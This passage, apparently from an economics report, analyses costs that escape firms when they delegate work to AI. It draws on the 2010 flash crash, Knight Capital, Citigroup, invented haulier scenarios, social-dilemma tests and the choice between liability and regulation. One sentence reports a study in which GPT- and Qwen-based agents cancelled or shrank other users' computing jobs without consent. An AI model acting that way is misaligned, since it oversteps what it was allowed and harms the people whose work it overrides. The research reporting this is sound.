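| 2:51 pm | The program finishes |
| 3:08 pm | The E-mini is close to its earlier price, and most shares have recovered |

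An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, caused the pause. It is meant to stop chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed.

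### From futures to shares

The fall had already spread to the stock market through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling a near-equivalent where it is expensive. When the E-mini became cheap, arbitrageurs bought it and sold shares in the same companies. They also sold SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the companies in the S&P 500 and trades like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps prices in the two markets close together, but that afternoon it also passed the selling pressure from the E-mini to the stock market.

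Hundreds of individual shares then ran out of buyers, mostly after the E-mini had begun to recover. The trading firms told SEC interviewers that prices had moved so fast that their systems hit internal limits on risk and losses. The firms could not tell whether the prices were real. A firm couldn't safely trade on wrong data, and it might not want to trade even if the data were right. The interviewers had expected to hear about incompatible exchange rules.

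Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, others offered to trade less, and many stopped altogether. In *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting* (2011), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, called these "rational responses by individual market participants" that were extremely disruptive together.

With real buyers gone, some orders to sell at any price were filled at stub quotes. These were bids at prices such as one cent, posted by market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) only to meet a duty to show a price. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Some orders to buy were filled at very high stub quotes from sellers, and Apple briefly traded for almost $100,000 a share.

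### Who lost money

Most of the money lost in the crash went to someone else. Anyone who sold Accenture for one cent lost almost $40 a share, and the buyer gained the same amount unless the exchange cancelled the trade. These were transfers, in the sense used for the haulier's accident. The real losses were harder to see. They included the work of investigating and settling disputed trades, and any investment that did not happen because people trusted the market less. Individual investors did pull back afterwards, but they may have had other reasons.

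| Who | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| The large seller | Lost an estimated $98.6m to $229.8m by selling too cheaply |
| People who sold at 60% or more below the 2:40 pm price | Had their trades cancelled |
| People who sold at smaller discounts | Generally had to accept the price |
| Buyers at low prices | Gained, unless an exchange cancelled the trade |
| Many short-term traders | Had a highly profitable day, according to Schapiro |

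The estimate of the seller's loss comes from INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in which the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld. It amounts to between 2.4% and 5.6% of the $4.1bn order. Waddell & Reed said it was hedging its funds' shares, so the loss would have fallen on the funds' investors. A manager that charges 1% of assets a year would lose only $1m to $2.3m in annual fees if its funds shrank by the amount of that loss. The firm that chose the program may therefore have borne very little of even its own side's loss.

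The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and ETFs, including many trades that came from individual investors' orders. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 pm price, so people who sold at similar prices could be treated very differently. If a share was worth $50 at 2:40 pm, someone who sold 100 of them at $19 (62% less) got the shares back, while someone who sold 100 at $21 (58% less) lost $2,900.

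Even shareholders in large companies could suffer heavy losses that fell well short of the cut-off. Procter & Gamble traded as much as 36% down on the day, and almost 500,000 of its shares changed hands in the minute it hit that low. None of those trades came near the cut-off, although the price rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes.

Cancelling trades also creates new losers. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of the $50 shares at $19 and resold them at $45, making $26,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still owes 1,000 shares to the second buyer. Buying them at $50 turns the profit into a $5,000 loss. Traders who fear this have less reason to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed. The staffs heard complaints that the cancellation process was not transparent.

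### Individual investors' stop-loss orders

Many individual investors use stop-loss orders to limit their losses. A stop-loss order normally turns into an order to sell at whatever price is available, so on 6 May these orders added to investors' losses instead. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, said the crash triggered an estimated $2bn or more of individuals' stop-loss orders between 2:30 and 3 pm. If each had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, these investors would have lost more than $200m compared with selling at the close.

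Schapiro called the second figure a hypothetical illustration, so the $200m loss is hypothetical too. It may be too high, although Schapiro described 10% as very conservative. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies closed at about 10,520 that day, after a low of about 9,870. Someone who sold the whole index at its lowest point would have received only about 6% less than the closing price. According to the staffs, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 pm sold for within 10% of their 2:40 pm price. But a falling price triggers a stop-loss order, so these orders probably clustered in the shares that fell furthest. At an average discount of 5%, the loss would be $100m. It would be smaller still if exchanges later cancelled any of the triggered orders.

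### Whether anyone had to pay

These investors had little chance of compensation. Their brokers had carried out their instructions, and the investors had no contract with the fund manager whose sell order came first. A tort claim would have been for pure economic loss, against a defendant whose sale was legal. The regulators did not accuse the fund manager of breaking any rule, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, called the manager's orders legitimate and consistent with market practice.

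Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, was the only person to face charges connected to the crash. In April 2015 US authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. They alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and agreed to pay over $38m. That sum was three times his gains from years of spoofing, and did not depend on what other investors lost on 6 May. Prosecutors put his profit that day at about $879,000.

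### The argument over the cause

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash, before the investigators had an explanation. They already knew about the order to sell 75,000 contracts, but half of the sales had happened after prices began to recover. The final report still gave the order a leading role in the crash, which happened when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce.

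CME Group disagreed. The order made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of it was sold while prices were rising, and other traders did not know its total size.

The 1.3% figure is a weak defence because most of the day's volume was traders passing contracts to one another, which is a poor guide to how many more contracts anyone wanted to hold. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, treats the holdings of intermediaries as the relevant comparison. These are the high-frequency traders and market makers who buy from one person and sell to another. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. The program had sold almost six times that number by the time prices hit bottom.

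The 5% figure is a better objection, but the program's design may explain it. The program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its sales would be only 4.5% of the current minute's volume. Berman added that the order did its damage by changing what other traders did over several minutes, so its individual sales need not coincide with each drop in price.

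Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every trade, including the account behind it, and found that high-frequency traders did not behave unusually during the crash. The relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings was the same while prices collapsed as on the three previous days, though the slower market makers did behave differently. Within any given second, high-frequency traders also tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. A firm that tested a high-frequency trading program on ordinary days would have found nothing wrong, and the program would have done the same thing in the crash.

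Schapiro's comparison with an earlier crash helps explain why that was not enough. On 28 May 1962 the specialists, traders whose job was to keep the market orderly, were net buyers while prices fell, and the Dow dropped by at most 6.3%. In 2010 high-frequency traders did more than half of all trading and were net sellers during the fall, which reached 9.9%. The specialists had obligations that the high-frequency traders did not, but two crashes are too few to show that the specialists made the difference.

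Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They found that prices in different markets moved apart just before the crash, a sign that arbitrage had broken down. E-mini sellers could then rely only on E-mini buyers, rather than on everyone who wanted US shares. At one point someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their explanation fits with the official account if arbitrage spread the selling at first and then failed when E-mini sellers most needed outside buyers.

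The case that Sarao caused the crash looks much weaker. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined E-mini orders by the millisecond, including unfilled ones. Sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash in a pattern that matched the spoofing allegations. But they were far from the current price, and in the researchers' data such orders had little or no effect on later prices. By the government's own account, Sarao had also turned off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

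Aldrich and colleagues conclude that the large order and the unsettled market are enough to explain the crash. They also find that public reports of SPY trades arrived increasingly late as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The delay might have frightened traders, or it might just have been a result of heavy trading. Berman's interviews support the second explanation, because most firms that withdrew used direct data from the exchanges instead of the public feed.

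In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". This makes it hard to decide who should pay for the damage. Suppose a crash costs $90m and happens only if a large order, a nervous market and a wave of withdrawals coincide. Removing any one of the three would save the full $90m. If the firm responsible for each had to pay everything it could have prevented, the three would pay $270m in total, three times the damage. If they split the $90m equally, each would save only $30m by preventing the crash, and so would ignore two thirds of the benefit.

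### Knight Capital and Citigroup

A faulty trading program can also cost its owner far more than it costs anyone else. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, incoming orders activated old code on the eighth, which kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to a 2013 SEC order.

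Knight lost over $460m and had to give investors most of the company in return for a $400m rescue. It was also fined $12m. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other people traded at distorted prices too. But the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Cancelling the rest would have moved much of the loss from Knight to the traders who had dealt with it.

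Knight's losses show the limits of relying on a firm's own share of the cost to prevent failures. Knight bore nearly all of the cost of its mistake and still did not prevent it. Its systems had sent 97 internal emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A firm cannot respond to the risk of a loss, however large, if it does not know it has a problem.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58m of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444bn. The bank's controls blocked $255bn of it, and the remaining $189bn went to a program that would have sold it in portions over the day. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4bn of sales. Sweden's main share index had fallen by as much as 8%, and other European markets also dropped.

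The warning system failed because it displayed 711 messages in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading further. Citigroup lost $48m on the trades. In 2024 two British regulators fined it £61.6m and the German regulator fined it about €13m, a total of roughly $90m.

| Event | Loss to the firm or its clients | Fines on the firm |
|---|---|---|
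| Flash crash, 2010 | $98.6m–$229.8m (estimate) | None |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460m | $12m |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $48m | About $90m |

Under Pigou's reasoning, a charge should match the harm that falls on others. No reliable public estimate of that harm exists for any of the three events, so it is impossible to say whether the fines were high enough. The fines were also not proportional to the firms' own losses. Knight's fine was less than 3% of its loss, which may be reasonable because it had already lost so much. Citigroup's was almost twice its loss. The money from Citigroup's fine went to governments, not to investors who had sold during the fall.

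### A cascade among hauliers

The trading programs of 2010 followed their users' instructions. The large seller's mistake was to give its program an instruction that left out price and time, so this was not strictly a reliability failure. The firms that withdrew did not share a model, so buying AI systems from different developers would not prevent a similar cascade. Testing each system separately would probably not reveal the risk.

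Suppose one of the ten hauliers stops working and its customers send urgent bookings to the other nine. The nine firms' AI systems have never handled such a surge. One system treats it as a data error and stops accepting loads until a person checks it, and another reaches its hourly limit on new work. Both precautions are sensible for a haulier on its own, but they send more bookings to the remaining firms.

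If each stopped haulier causes an average of *R* others to stop, and *R* is below 1, the expected total in a large industry is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*).

Suppose each stopped haulier causes a loss of $10m, and the first one bears $6m of its own loss and nothing else:

| *R* | Expected number stopped | Total loss | First haulier's internalised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10m | 60% |
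| 0.5 | 2 | $20m | 30% |
| 0.8 | 5 | $50m | 12% |
| 0.9 | 10 | $100m | 6% |

With only ten hauliers the totals would be somewhat lower, because the cascade runs out of firms. The table also assumes that losses rise in proportion to the number of firms stopped. Even so, a small error in *R* changes the totals a lot when *R* is high, and a haulier cannot estimate *R* from its own records because it depends on how the other nine companies have set up their systems.

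Haulage is slower than share trading, so people would have more time to step in. But a cascade in haulage could do more lasting damage, because food that spoils in a depot is lost to everybody. In the flash crash, share prices recovered within half an hour, and much of what one trader lost another gained.

AI agents could reduce the danger if they understand more than the 2010 programs did. A capable agent told to sell 75,000 contracts might notice that buyers were disappearing and slow down or ask its user. It might also decide, as the trading firms did, that it was prudent to stop trading. Either choice could be right for its owner, but the two would have opposite effects on everyone else.

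### AI investors in a simulated run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how two kinds of AI behave when one investor's exit can harm the rest (*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, European Central Bank bulletin, May 2026). In their simulations, each AI agent decides whether to keep its shares in a mutual fund or redeem them for cash. A fund with very weak investments fails whatever the agents do, and one with very strong investments survives even if everyone redeems. Between these extremes, the fund survives if everyone stays and fails if everyone leaves, so an agent's best choice depends on what the others will do.

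Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible action and adjusts it based on the result. These agents coordinated on the wrong choice, all redeeming even when the fund was strong enough that no agent had a good reason to.

The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is better on average, at 1.35. But if an agent initially scores staying at 1.35 and moves that score halfway towards each new result, one failure cuts it to 0.675, and the agent redeems. Unless it sometimes tries staying again, it gets no evidence that would correct the score.

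Each agent in this run has learned from its own experience that staying is dangerous, so, unlike in the flash crash, the agents do not need to see others leave and panic. This is closer to correlation risk, because the same learning method produces the same mistake in separate agents.

The other agents were language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation and did not learn from past payoffs. They never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different choices because they reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the instructions contained no reason to expect one over the other.

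Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models' beliefs more alike and led them to the same action. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning agents, which based their choices on past results. The researchers suggest that tools such as trading pauses may still be needed to limit withdrawals when markets are in trouble.

The language models' disagreement is compatible with the finding by Ross and colleagues that AI traders misread false news together. Copies of a model can make different choices when nothing tells them what to expect, but act alike when they all read the same misleading message. A bank that tests its AI system only in the first situation could underestimate how likely the system is to join a run.

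The simulations are too simple to predict how often real AI investors would cause a run. The fund is stylised, and Q-learning is only one family of trading methods. The researchers also used a language model to infer what each agent believed about the others from its written reasoning, which may not show what drove its choice. The contrast between the two kinds of agent is more useful than the exact redemption rates, because both had the same goal in the same market but put the fund at risk in different ways.

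## Judging whether competing firms are in a social dilemma

Whether competing firms are in a social dilemma depends on how much each firm's delegation harms its rivals. Harm to others can create a social dilemma only among people who face the same kind of decision. An investor who leaves a fund, for example, can harm the other investors, who must also decide whether to leave. A haulier whose lorry hits a motorist also harms someone else, but the motorist will never choose a dispatching system, so that harm doesn't put hauliers in a social dilemma with one another.

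### The dilemma test

Suppose *n* firms each decide whether to delegate. Three amounts describe the yearly effect of one firm's delegation:

- *a* is the firm's own net gain, after subtracting the losses it expects to bear.
- *c* is the expected cost to each of the other firms.
- *b* is the expected cost to outsiders, such as customers and bystanders.

A firm can't escape its rivals' mistakes by holding back, so delegating pays whenever *a* is positive, whatever the others do. If everyone delegates, each firm gains *a* but also loses *c* for each of its *n* − 1 rivals. The firms are in a social dilemma if

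(*n* − 1) × *c* > *a*.

If the left side is smaller than *a*, they are in a harmony game. Society as a whole loses from delegation if

(*n* − 1) × *c* + *b* > *a*.

For the ten invented hauliers, *a* is $20,000 and *b* is $40,000. The original $10m pile-up hurt no rival hauliers, so *c* was zero. A serious failure might cost every other haulier $100,000, perhaps because insurers raise premiums for the whole trade. Delegation adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a failure, so *c* would be 1% of that, or $1,000. If the government restricted night driving after the crash and the restriction cost each rival $500,000, *c* would be $5,000.

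| Cost to each other haulier (*c*) | Each haulier's result if all ten delegate | Hauliers and outsiders together | Situation among the hauliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$20,000 | −$200,000 | Harmony game |
| $1,000 | +$11,000 | −$290,000 | Harmony game |
| $5,000 | −$25,000 | −$650,000 | Social dilemma |

The hauliers are no longer in a harmony game once *c* passes about $2,200, which is $20,000 divided by nine. The outsiders' losses don't affect that threshold. Even if *b* were $4m, the hauliers would still be in a harmony game at a *c* of $1,000.

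A payoff table for two firms shows the difference. In the table, the only competitor bears the whole cost that nine rivals would otherwise share, which is $9,000 in the harmony game and $45,000 in the dilemma. Each cell gives haulier A's yearly result, then haulier B's.

Harmony game:

| | B delegates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | $11,000, $11,000 | $20,000, −$9,000 |
| **A holds back** | −$9,000, $20,000 | $0, $0 |

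Social dilemma:

| | B delegates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | −$25,000, −$25,000 | $20,000, −$45,000 |
| **A holds back** | −$45,000, $20,000 | $0, $0 |

In both tables, A is $20,000 better off delegating, whatever B does. This leads both hauliers to their best joint result in the harmony game, but in the dilemma each loses $25,000, whereas each would have had zero if neither had delegated.

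More competitors can turn a harmony game into a dilemma. If *c* were $1,000, the hauliers would be in a dilemma if there were 22 of them. This assumes that every extra haulier loses the full $1,000. If a failure instead costs the trade a fixed sum that the rivals share, *c* falls as their number grows.

### What counts as a cost to rivals

Customers gain some of what rivals lose. Suppose delegation saves each haulier $120,000 a year, so that *a* is $60,000, and each haulier that delegates also forces its nine rivals to cut their rates, which loses them $7,000 a year each. The rivals lose $63,000 in total, which is more than *a*, so the hauliers are in a dilemma, and if all ten delegate, each ends up $3,000 worse off. But their customers gain the $63,000. Society therefore gains $20,000 from each delegation, which is *a* minus the $40,000 of expected losses to outsiders. An agreement not to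 delegate would protect the hauliers at their customers' expense.

*c* can also be negative, because rivals may gain the customers of a haulier that fails. Its value depends largely on whom people blame. When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, the cost fell on the company whose cars had caused the problem. If a regulator instead responds to one firm's failure by restricting every firm that uses AI, careful firms bear some of the cost and *c* rises.

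A constant *c* is also a simplification, because losses can rise steeply when many hauliers fail together. Suppose each haulier loses $300 a year multiplied by the square of the number of rivals that delegate:

| Hauliers that delegate | Result for each that delegates | Result for each that holds back | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | −$300 | $17,300 |
| 4 | $17,300 | −$4,800 | $40,400 |
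| 7 | $9,200 | −$14,700 | $20,300 |
| 10 | −$4,300 | – | −$43,000 |

When the first haulier delegates, its nine rivals lose only $2,700 in total, so anyone who applied the test then would find a harmony game. The trade as a whole does best when four hauliers delegate, but each of the other six could still gain $20,000 by joining them. Evidence from the first few firms to adopt AI can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about a trade in which every firm uses it.

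### Motives to copy rivals or to differ from them

How steeply joint losses rise depends partly on whether firms choose the same AI system. Firms have reasons both to copy one another and to differ. One reason to copy is that the shared system may be the most reliable. Beale and colleagues described the same problem for banks that hold the same assets.

Managers may also copy to protect their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputation may imitate others' investments and ignore their own information, which can be rational for them but inefficient for society. The model assumes that able managers see parts of the same truth, whereas less able ones see unrelated noise, so agreeing with others is a sign of ability. Because even able managers can be unlucky, a failed investment hurts a manager's reputation less if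 others made it too. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of lecture slides on the model, calls this motive "share the blame".

For example, suppose that half of all managers are good judges of AI systems and always agree with one another, while the rest decide by tossing a coin. When a system is going to fail, the good judges wrongly favour it 40% of the time. If one manager bought the failed system and a manager at another firm rejected it, the chance that the buyer is a good judge falls from 50% to 27%. If both bought it, the chance rises to 57%. A manager who doubts a popular system therefore has a reason to buy it anyway.

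Some managers probably have a stronger motive to follow the herd than others. In the model from *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a strong reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and a bad result damages them less. Herding is more likely when experts have highly correlated information. Ten operations managers who all read the same published rankings of AI models may have very similar information.

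Rescues give a firm its own reason to copy its competitors. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argued in *Too many to fail* that healthy banks can take over a few failed ones, but when many fail at once, a regulator will find it best to bail out some or all of them. Banks that expect this have a reason to fail together. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, made a related argument about support such as low interest rates, which helps all troubled banks at once.

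A firm can also have the opposite motive, because it can profit from being the only one still working. In *Last bank standing* (2002), banks that survive while others fail earn more, because taking over the failed banks leaves them with fewer competitors. Perotti and Suarez therefore call risky lending a strategic substitute, meaning that a bank has less reason to take a risk when its rivals are taking it.

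We can compare the two motives using the haulage example. A haulier that fails alone bears a cost of $6m. Suppose the government would pay each haulier $4m to get food moving again if all ten stopped. At a 1% chance of failure, sharing a system with the other nine would then cost a haulier an expected $20,000 a year, compared with $60,000 for an equally reliable system of its own. To make up the $40,000 difference, a haulier with its own system would have to earn about $4m extra whenever the other nine stopped, which is a lot for a firm with room for only a fifth more loads.

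Without the rescue, any extra profit would favour the different system. A government is less likely to rescue hauliers than banks, so in most trades managers' concern for their own reputations may be the more important reason to copy. *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* shows that helping surviving banks to buy failed ones gives banks a reason to differ, whereas bailing out the failed banks gives them a reason to herd.

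### Evidence for a harmony game

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that markets reward reliability. If so, a firm whose AI system often fails will lose business, and *a* may become negative before the firm does much harm to anyone else. But reputation does little to protect bystanders. It can also fail to protect careful competitors, because customers who lose trust in AI dispatching generally will take their business away from careful hauliers too.

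Some experimental evidence also suggests that delegation can benefit other people. In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Each group played three games with different kinds of AI help:

- an Advisor, which recommended a move
- a Coach, which commented on the player's own plan
- a Delegate, which made the move itself

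The Advisor, the Coach and the Delegate all used the same language model. The researchers measured the share of the maximum possible gains from trade that each group achieved. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, had averaged 0.537. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084, while the Advisor and the Coach made little difference. People often rejected the Advisor's suggestions or made them more cautious, whereas the Delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

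Players who had access to the Delegate but never used it to make an offer earned about 22% more than people in the earlier groups. One player's delegation helped the others, so *c* in the test was negative.

Neither result is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10 for the groups and 0.16 for the non-users). The non-users had also chosen to play for themselves, and the researchers suspect some were better bargainers. The Advisor games had a similar number of good AI offers, but non-users gained nothing in them, which supports that suspicion.

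*Choose Your Agent* calls people's reluctance to delegate a "social dilemma of adoption". Only 19% preferred the Delegate, while 44% preferred the Advisor, and many said they wanted to stay in control. If giving up control bothers a player enough, *a* is negative even though the group would gain from the player's delegation. If we count only the money, the game looks closer to a harmony game.

The experiment has the same structure as competitive delegation, but it is not about reliability. The AI played this game better than people did, scoring 0.595 when it played every side, and a bad trade could not injure a bystander.

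### When every user has a separate agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found worse group results when each person had their own AI agent than when one agent, the coordinator, served everyone. They tested five models in 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something scarce. The results for Claude Opus 5 were typical:

| What the users shared | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents that could send messages |
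|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, with shared food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator met a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

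These failures resemble the reliability problem more than the bargaining game does, because agents that could do each job alone failed to do it in a group. Ten hauliers' dispatching agents might similarly miss slots at a shared loading dock even if each agent works well alone.

But the comparison does not establish a social dilemma. Paliskara and colleagues compared two ways of delegating, but did not compare delegation with human work. They also did not measure whether one user would gain by leaving the coordinator for a separate agent. Without those two comparisons, we cannot tell whether self-interest leads the users to a worse result.

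Much of the trouble looks like poor coordination rather than a social dilemma. In the food and travel setting, in runs where an agent placed an order, that agent was sent the special request at least 94% of the time but saw it in time in only 47–67% of runs. When the researchers stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without this change. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. In a true dilemma, each user would still have had a reason to ignore a fix that helped the group.

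With the computing budget, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, though the group usually got more done in the runs where this happened. A bigger problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Agents can also fail as a group because they think too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete at most eight jobs. Giving every agent in a group a different number in its instructions raised the average for one model, Sol, from 6.00 jobs to 7.25. Giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. The agents requested the most popular option about equally often in both cases, so the improvement came from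 spreading those requests more evenly between groups. Another model, Haiku, chose the same option every time, whatever its instructions contained. Better coordination could fix this failure to take turns without changing the agents' goals.

### Models that produce a dilemma

Several formal models from 2026 produce a dilemma, but most are about a different harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI. Those workers then spend less, so every firm sells less. Suppose replacing one worker saves a firm $25,000 a year but removes $35,000 of spending from an industry of ten equal firms. The firm loses $3,500 of those sales itself and still gains $21,500. Its nine rivals lose the other $31,500, so by the dilemma test all the firms would do better if none replaced such a worker.

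A cheaper AI system can remove this dilemma for some tasks. If the saving were $70,000, the firms would jointly gain even after losing $35,000 of sales. In the model, each further task can also be harder to automate than the last, so the net saving shrinks until firms reach tasks where a dilemma exists. With one set of illustrative figures and many competitors, firms automate twice as much as is best for them jointly.

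Those figures assume that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. That seems far too high for a single trade, since former dispatchers spend little on haulage, though it may be more realistic for a whole economy. The harm in the model is lost demand, which would occur even if the AI systems never made a mistake, so the model shares the structure of the hauliers' problem but is not evidence about reliability.

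*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers who each choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first. The system may be unsafe, and its developer bears only part of the harm if it is. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market. Both firms may therefore release too soon, even when waiting would give them higher combined profits.

This is more likely when the two systems are similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful rival that already has most of the customers. But similarity can also have the opposite effect, because each firm may wait to learn from its rival's experience whether its own system is safe. Hauliers are similarly tempted to let a competitor test a new dispatcher. That competitor then bears all the risk while the others learn from the test, which is another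 way for *c* to be negative.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who rely on AI without checking its answers. Each person saves effort, but together they lower the standards of knowledge that everyone depends on. The model is relevant to reliability because the harm comes from unchecked errors. But the paper is purely theoretical and gives no estimate of how much one person's carelessness harms others. Without that estimate, we cannot tell whether the condition for a dilemma holds in a real industry.

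### Ways out, and what firms lobby for

AI agents might also help firms escape a dilemma. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) considers agents that can carry out conditional plans for their owners. In the two-haulier dilemma, each firm could instruct its agent to keep human dispatchers for as long as the other firm does. Both would then get $0 instead of −$25,000. The paper warns that the same technology could make it easier for competitors to coordinate tacitly, and hauliers could use it to keep their rates high. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative in practice.

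The rules firms lobby for offer a clue about whether they are in a social dilemma. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled developers racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. In their model, each firm spends a smaller share of its resources on safety as more firms join. A firm may keep racing even when it expects the technology to do more harm than good, because it would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part. Such firms can benefit from a rule that slows everyone down, which may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions.

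The model describes a race between developers in which the main danger is a catastrophe, so its results are of little direct use for judging firms that buy an ordinary dispatching system. But the same reasoning applies to them. If the ten hauliers asked for a rule requiring all of them to employ a reviewer, that would be some evidence that one firm's failures were costing the others money. It would not be proof, because large hauliers might also support the rule if they expected that smaller competitors couldn't afford it.

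## Choosing a remedy for each kind of escaped cost

One way to deal with escaped costs is to require every haulier to employ a reviewer. Another is to make each haulier pay for more of the harm it causes and let it decide what to do. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability, which makes a firm pay after an accident, and regulation, which sets requirements beforehand.

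| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm knows more than the authorities | The authorities know more than the firm |
| Ability to pay | The firm can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know whom to sue and have enough at stake | Harm is thinly spread or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | Checking compliance is cheaper than arguing over each accident |

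Liability suits the injuries in the invented pile-up. The haulier knows its schedules better than an inspector would, it can pay, and the victims know whose lorry hit them. Liability does not suit the traffic jam, because nobody will sue over a lost hour, so regulation is better there. Regulation is also better for joint failures, because one haulier cannot see which rivals rely on the same model, but an authority can ask them all. Ten hauliers also probably could not pay for a $1bn standstill.

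Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best for society. A regulator doesn't know each firm's risks exactly, so its standard will be too lax for some firms. Liability gives those firms a reason to do more than the standard requires.

### Stricter liability and compulsory insurance

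Under strict liability, the pile-up's victims would not have to prove carelessness, so fewer of them would settle for small sums. If bystanders then recovered $2m of their $3m loss instead of $1m, the share of the losses that the haulier bears would rise from 60% to 70%. That is still below the 80% at which it would give up an unreviewed AI system, but it is enough to make it hire the $50,000 reviewer.

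| Haulier's share | Its yearly gain without the reviewer | With the reviewer | Result for society of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $20,000 | $15,000 | −$20,000 |
| 70% | $10,000 | $12,500 | +$5,000 |

A reviewer prevents $75,000 of expected loss a year, so the haulier will hire one once it bears more than two thirds of that loss. A remedy can therefore work without making the firm pay for everything or stop using AI.

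Strict liability gives a haulier with only $1m of assets much less incentive to take care, because the haulier can lose at most 10% of the $10m. Compulsory insurance can restore that incentive if the premium reflects how the haulier uses AI and the required cover is large enough. Since the 1980s, American law has required most interstate hauliers of ordinary freight to carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance, but a claim by one badly injured motorist could use up all of it.

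Such a law would also have to stop insurers from excluding AI failures. But insurers that have to cover a risk they cannot measure may charge so much that small hauliers, including careful ones, leave the trade.

### Punitive damages for near misses

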